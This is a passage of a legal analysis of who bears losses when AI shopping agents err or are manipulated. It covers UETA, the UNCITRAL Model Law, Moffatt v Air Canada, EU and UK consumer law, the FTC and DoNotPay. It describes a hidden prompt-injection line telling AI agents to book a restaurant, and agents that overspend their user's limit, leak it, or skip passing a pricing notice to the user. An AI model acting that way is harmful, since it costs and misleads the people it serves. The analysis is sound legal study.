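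This rule helps a person who orders ten jackets instead of one, but not the buyer in the $25,000 car example, whose agent made the mistake. The official comments call that a system error and mostly leave it to the general law of mistake. A buyer who mistyped the limit as $42,000 probably couldn't use the rule either, because they made the mistake with their own agent, not the dealer's.

Another part of section 10 might be more useful. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the one that did can escape an error that the procedure would have caught. AP2's signed spending limit looks like such a procedure, because the merchant has to check the purchase against it. If a dealer agreed to use AP2 and then skipped the check, the buyer might be able to undo the sale. The dealer could reply that section 10 covers only errors in transmission, and that the message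 arrived exactly as the buyer's agent wrote it.

Otherwise the buyer must rely on the general law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, American courts usually release that side only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Paying $1,000 too much for a car is hardly unconscionable, so the case would depend on what the dealer knew.

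### A test for unexpected actions

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has its own model law to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to determine who answers for an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors a court might consider when identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company doesn't become the buyer just because it runs the software as a service.

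Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits the user's risk. If a system does something its user could not reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

Both conditions can be disputed. A dealer could argue that buyers should expect this if they use a weak model, like those that regularly went over budget in Zhu and colleagues' simulations. The buyer could answer that few shoppers know about such tests. UNCITRAL accepts that technical information may not be decisive if the user couldn't readily understand it.

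The table applies these rules to the used car. The last column is for a buyer who lives in the European Union (EU) and bought the car online from a business.

| What the agent did | American law of mistake | Article 8, where enacted | EU withdrawal right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $25,000, and the dealer knew nothing of the limit | Buyer probably has to pay | Buyer probably has to pay | Buyer can return the car within 14 days |
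| Paid $25,000 after revealing the $24,000 limit | Buyer has a good argument | Dealer probably can't rely on the deal | Buyer can return the car within 14 days |
| Paid $23,900, within the limit | Buyer has to pay | Buyer has to pay | Buyer can return the car within 14 days |

An agent that reveals its user's spending limit weakens the user's bargaining position, but it also strengthens the user's legal position if the agent then agrees to pay more than that limit. A dealer who has read that the buyer can spend only $24,000 can hardly claim not to have known that agreeing to pay $25,000 was a mistake.

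But perhaps only the dealer's agent read that message. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on what a party "knows" when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. A programmer who builds a dealer's agent knows nothing about any particular buyer, so this approach would make it harder for the buyer to get out of the deal. Article 8 is better for the buyer because it also covers what the dealer should have known.

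Article 8 would probably help sellers more than buyers. If a customer talks the dealer's agent into selling the car for $200, the customer can see that something has gone wrong, and the dealer could probably refuse to hand over the car. But if the buyer's agent agrees to pay $25,000 when its limit is lower, the dealer sees nothing wrong, because the limit is private. A seller's standard terms could exclude Article 8, since it applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. A court might strike out such a term as unfair to consumers, because the Model Law leaves consumer protection law in place.

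Neither contract law nor consumer law helps a buyer whose agent simply haggled badly. A contract at $23,900 is valid even though the buyer gets only $100 of the $4,000 surplus.

### When the company's agent is wrong

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

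In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

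The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned careless misinformation, so it doesn't settle whether a company must honour a discount that its agent agrees to. But it fits a wider trend of holding companies responsible for their automated systems. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would stop companies from excusing a breach of the law by blaming an automated system. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds a business responsible for an AI agent's actions as it would for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent, as Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains.

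The outcome might have been different if Moffatt had used a consumer agent. The claim depended on reasonable reliance, and an airline could argue that an agent able to read both pages in a second should have noticed the contradiction. If the agent did notice, the user might have no claim. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* similarly says that if a company omits information and the agent finds it anyway, the omission may have caused no loss. The company would still have broken the law, and a regulator could punish it.

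Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a consumer's agent could easily keep similar evidence by logging the conversation. UETA gives American companies some reason to allow this, because a company that prevents the other party from storing or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against that party.

### European rights that survive delegation

The European Law Institute is an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation. Its December 2023 interim report concluded that people who use a digital assistant (its term for a consumer agent) keep all their rights as consumers. It reasoned that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a person's status as a consumer doesn't depend on how much they actually know. This reading is well supported, though the cases the report cites were not about AI agents.

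The main rights in an online purchase come from the Consumer Rights Directive, which is binding through each country's law. Before the contract, a seller must provide information including the product's main features, the total price and whether it used automated decision-making to personalise that price. In the European Law Institute's view, the seller owes this information even if the agent already has it or the consumer never reads it. The institute wants sellers to provide it in both machine-readable and human-readable form. If an agent finds further information by itself, the institute would treat the consumer as having it only if the consumer could see it too, for instance in the agent's log.

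The directive's order-button rule also requires a seller to make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay. A button for placing the order must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the seller doesn't comply, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

It is less clear how this requirement applies when an agent places the order. If everything the agent does counts as the consumer's act, the agent's click should be enough. On a stricter reading, the consumer has to acknowledge the particular payment, and a general permission given earlier isn't enough. There may be no button when an agent orders through a software interface, but the seller still needs the acknowledgement. Asking the consumer to approve the final checkout would satisfy both readings. A seller that accepts orders from unsupervised agents may be unable to enforce them.

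The right of withdrawal is the most useful protection against an agent's mistakes. A consumer who buys goods at a distance from a business generally has 14 days after delivery to return them without giving a reason. The buyer of the $25,000 car therefore doesn't have to prove what the dealer knew. They may have to pay for the return, and for any loss in value if they did more than try the car out. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or goods made to order, so an agent that books the wrong holiday can still cost the consumer a lot of money. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

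Since June 2026, EU sellers have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, such as a button. The institute argues that agents should be able to use it. That would help a customer whose agent gets stuck in a deliberately tedious returns process, but only during the withdrawal period, so it couldn't be used to end a subscription that began last year.

A consumer who has to honour a bad contract may still have a claim against the agent's supplier. The European Law Institute treats an agent that makes decisions outside its expected range as a faulty product or service, for which existing EU directives make the supplier liable. This puts the loss on the supplier, which could have prevented it, rather than on the dealer, who often couldn't. The institute acknowledges that consumers may find such claims hard to pursue.

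### Whether misleading an agent misleads its user

Suppose a restaurant's online description contains a hidden line telling AI agents to book there. No person would see the line, so it isn't obvious that the restaurant has misled anyone.

The EU's main law on misleading business conduct is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive describes this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The restaurant could argue that such a person would either not see the hidden line or ignore it.

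The consumer can reply that the law already treats an agent's decision as the user's own. If the user has to pay for the meal because the agent booked it, a line that corrupted the agent's choice also distorted the user's. This seems the better reading, since it would be odd to hold users to their agents' decisions while letting sellers tamper with those decisions. But courts may hesitate to extend a definition that is plainly about people to cover AI agents.

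A court could also apply the directive's rule for practices that reach a particular group, and ask how the line affects the average person who shops through an agent. The result would then depend partly on how good the average agent is. Bansal and colleagues found that planted instructions worked far better on some models than on others. If the average agent resists a trick, people with cheap agents might get no protection from it, although they need it most. The directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but a court would have to interpret this broadly to apply it to a credulous agent.

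The Court of Justice reconsidered the concept of the average consumer in *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024. According to Hinrichs's commentary on the case, an Italian court had asked whether the concept should extend beyond the perfectly rational person of economic theory. The Court kept the existing definition but accepted that biases can impair people's decisions. This brings the concept closer to how people actually decide, which helps people under pressure from a website but does little for an agent that favours products in the top row.

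Some rules avoid the problem because they forbid specific conduct. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, such as concealing that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a seller that adds a paid extra through a preselected option must refund the payment. Agents usually missed such options in Guo and colleagues' tests, but an EU shopper could recover the money without showing that a reasonable person or agent would have missed the option.

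The trade associations EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent magazine and newspaper publishers, argue that courts can already deal with manipulative design. They cite a case in which a court found that a checkout broke existing German and EU law by pressing customers to buy ticket insurance, partly with an emotionally worded button for refusing it. The case shows that general rules can cover new designs, but the court was judging pressure on people. Agents in Guo and colleagues' tests mostly avoided guilt-inducing buttons, so the designs that work best on agents may look harmless to a judge.

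Truthful steering is even harder to challenge, and it worked well on the agents in Li and colleagues' tests. A shop that lists its most profitable kettle first has usually done nothing illegal, as long as it discloses any payment for the position and doesn't hide important facts.

### The dark-pattern ban and British law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a general ban on dark patterns. Online platforms may not design or run an interface that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service" or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This wording doesn't mention the average consumer. The Act's definition of an interface covers software in general, so it could include a connection built for agents.

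But the recipient is the person or company that uses the service, which again raises the question of whether manipulating an agent manipulates its user. The article also applies only to platforms such as marketplaces, not to a shop that sells only its own goods, and it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Many disputes between shoppers and sellers will therefore fall under the older directive. The European Law Institute recommended extending the protections against manipulation to digital assistants, and mentioned prompt injection as one of the risks. Its recommendation suggests that the existing text doesn't clearly cover these assistants.

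British law has a similar gap. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act uses the same idea of an average consumer for most misleading practices. Its consumer rules came into force in April 2025, and businesses that break them can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, as Pinsent Masons notes. The CMA can impose these fines without going to court first.

The Act also requires sellers to include unavoidable fees in the price they advertise. This protects agents as well as people, because a regulator only has to check what the seller displayed. In some of Li and colleagues' tests, fees revealed late in the purchase led even a strong agent to buy the wrong product. Enforcing this rule could prevent some of these mistakes without any new law about AI.

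### Reasonable consumers and unfair practices in America

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choice. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The argument about the restaurant's hidden line would therefore be much the same as in Europe.

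The FTC could also challenge the hidden line as an unfair practice, without showing that it deceived a person. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The line has no obvious benefit to anyone but the restaurant. The restaurant might answer that users could have avoided the harm by choosing a better agent or reviewing the booking, but people use agents so that they don't have to review everything.

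Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial harm, so small weekly overpayments by many consumers' agents could qualify. Individuals can't sue under section 5, but many state consumer laws let them sue. The FTC would also need to find the practice and measure its effect, and the audits described earlier could supply that evidence.

### The case against DoNotPay

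The company that supplies a consumer's automated help can also mislead the consumer. DoNotPay, whose software won one of the company's employees a discount from Comcast, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In a case against DoNotPay in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents.

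DoNotPay settled, and the FTC finalized its order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performed like a professional unless it had evidence.

No new law was necessary because the advertisements addressed people directly. The same reasoning would apply to a supplier that promised its agent would always find the lowest price. An average discount from the dealer's opening quote or a handful of successful chats would be weak evidence for that claim. But the case doesn't create a duty to supply a good agent. A supplier that makes modest claims, or none, could sell a poor negotiator without deceiving anyone. The proposed fiduciary duties would require the supplier to put the user's interests first.

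### New York's warning about prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from retailers. A business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a consumer's personal data must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Some businesses and some subscription discounts are exempt.

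The law doesn't ban personalised prices, and the notice doesn't reveal whether the customer is paying more or less than others. A person who sees it can check the price again without logging in. But a consumer agent may read the notice and carry on without telling its user. The law would work better for these shoppers if suppliers had their agents pass such notices on.

The definition of personal data could matter even more. It covers data that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device. If a seller's software works out a buyer's limit from the agent's questions, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the seller probably has to give the notice. But if a dealer chain has only learned what one popular agent usually accepts, as in the earlier example, it might be able to set prices on that basis without notice, even though the buyer would pay more because of the agent they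 chose.

### Reforms still on paper

The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could revise the "average consumer" standard and add rules on manipulative design. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve any proposal before it becomes law, so the Act does not bind businesses as of December 2026.

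Interest groups disagree about what the Digital Fairness Act should contain. The consumer organisation BEUC wants a new definition of the average consumer. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) repeats a European Commission estimate that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argues that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. It also opposes making companies prove that they acted fairly, although this could help a consumer whose only evidence is in the seller's logs. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes a compromise that would keep the definition but write the Court's recent case law into the Act's introductory text. This would be the easiest change to agree on, but a definition that takes more account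 of human weaknesses would still leave the position of agents unclear.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) for businesses whose agents answer customers' questions, process refunds or recommend products. According to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA expects these businesses to disclose that they use agents, to train, test and monitor them, and to fix problems promptly. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the CMA is likely to use its power to fine businesses.

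TLT's *Agentic AI* describes a separate CMA paper, published the same day in March, that covers agents and consumers more broadly. According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the CMA starts from the view that consumer law applies whether or not a person makes the decision. That favours consumers whose agents are tricked, though a regulator's view doesn't bind the courts. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* adds that the CMA is developing its own AI detection tools.

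The most detailed proposal on consumer agents comes from the European Law Institute, whose members adopted model rules in April 2025, as the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) reports. They are not law. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises several of them:

- Suppliers must let consumers confirm a contract or object to it before the agent concludes it, though consumers can opt out of this.
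- Suppliers have duties concerning conflicts of interest, and must warn users about trading partners that they know to be problematic.
- An agent's actions don't always count as the consumer's if it departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect.

The limit on attribution could release the buyer of the $25,000 car. If it applied regardless of what the dealer knew, it would be more generous to the buyer than UNCITRAL's Article 8, and a dealer who had done nothing wrong could lose a sale because of someone else's faulty software. Sophia Tang, a law professor, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but warned that some of the rules were rigid enough to hold back innovation. Letting the consumer object before the contract becomes binding would avoid much of the conflict, because the dealer would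 not yet have made a sale.

The institute's interim report also argued that sellers should not be able to ban consumer agents without good reason. A shop could then limit an agent's visits if it was worried about overloaded servers, but it would have a weaker case if it only wanted people to see its advertisements. In the Perplexity case, by contrast, the American appeals court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

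The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms, which companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. The project runs until March 2027. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* covers sales to consumers as well as deals between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a May 2026 draft that the institute had not approved, covers only business deals.

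American reforms are also at an early stage. Neither Senator Warner's draft bill on agents' loyalty nor the FTC's draft policy on personalised prices changes UETA's rules on who has to honour the deal.
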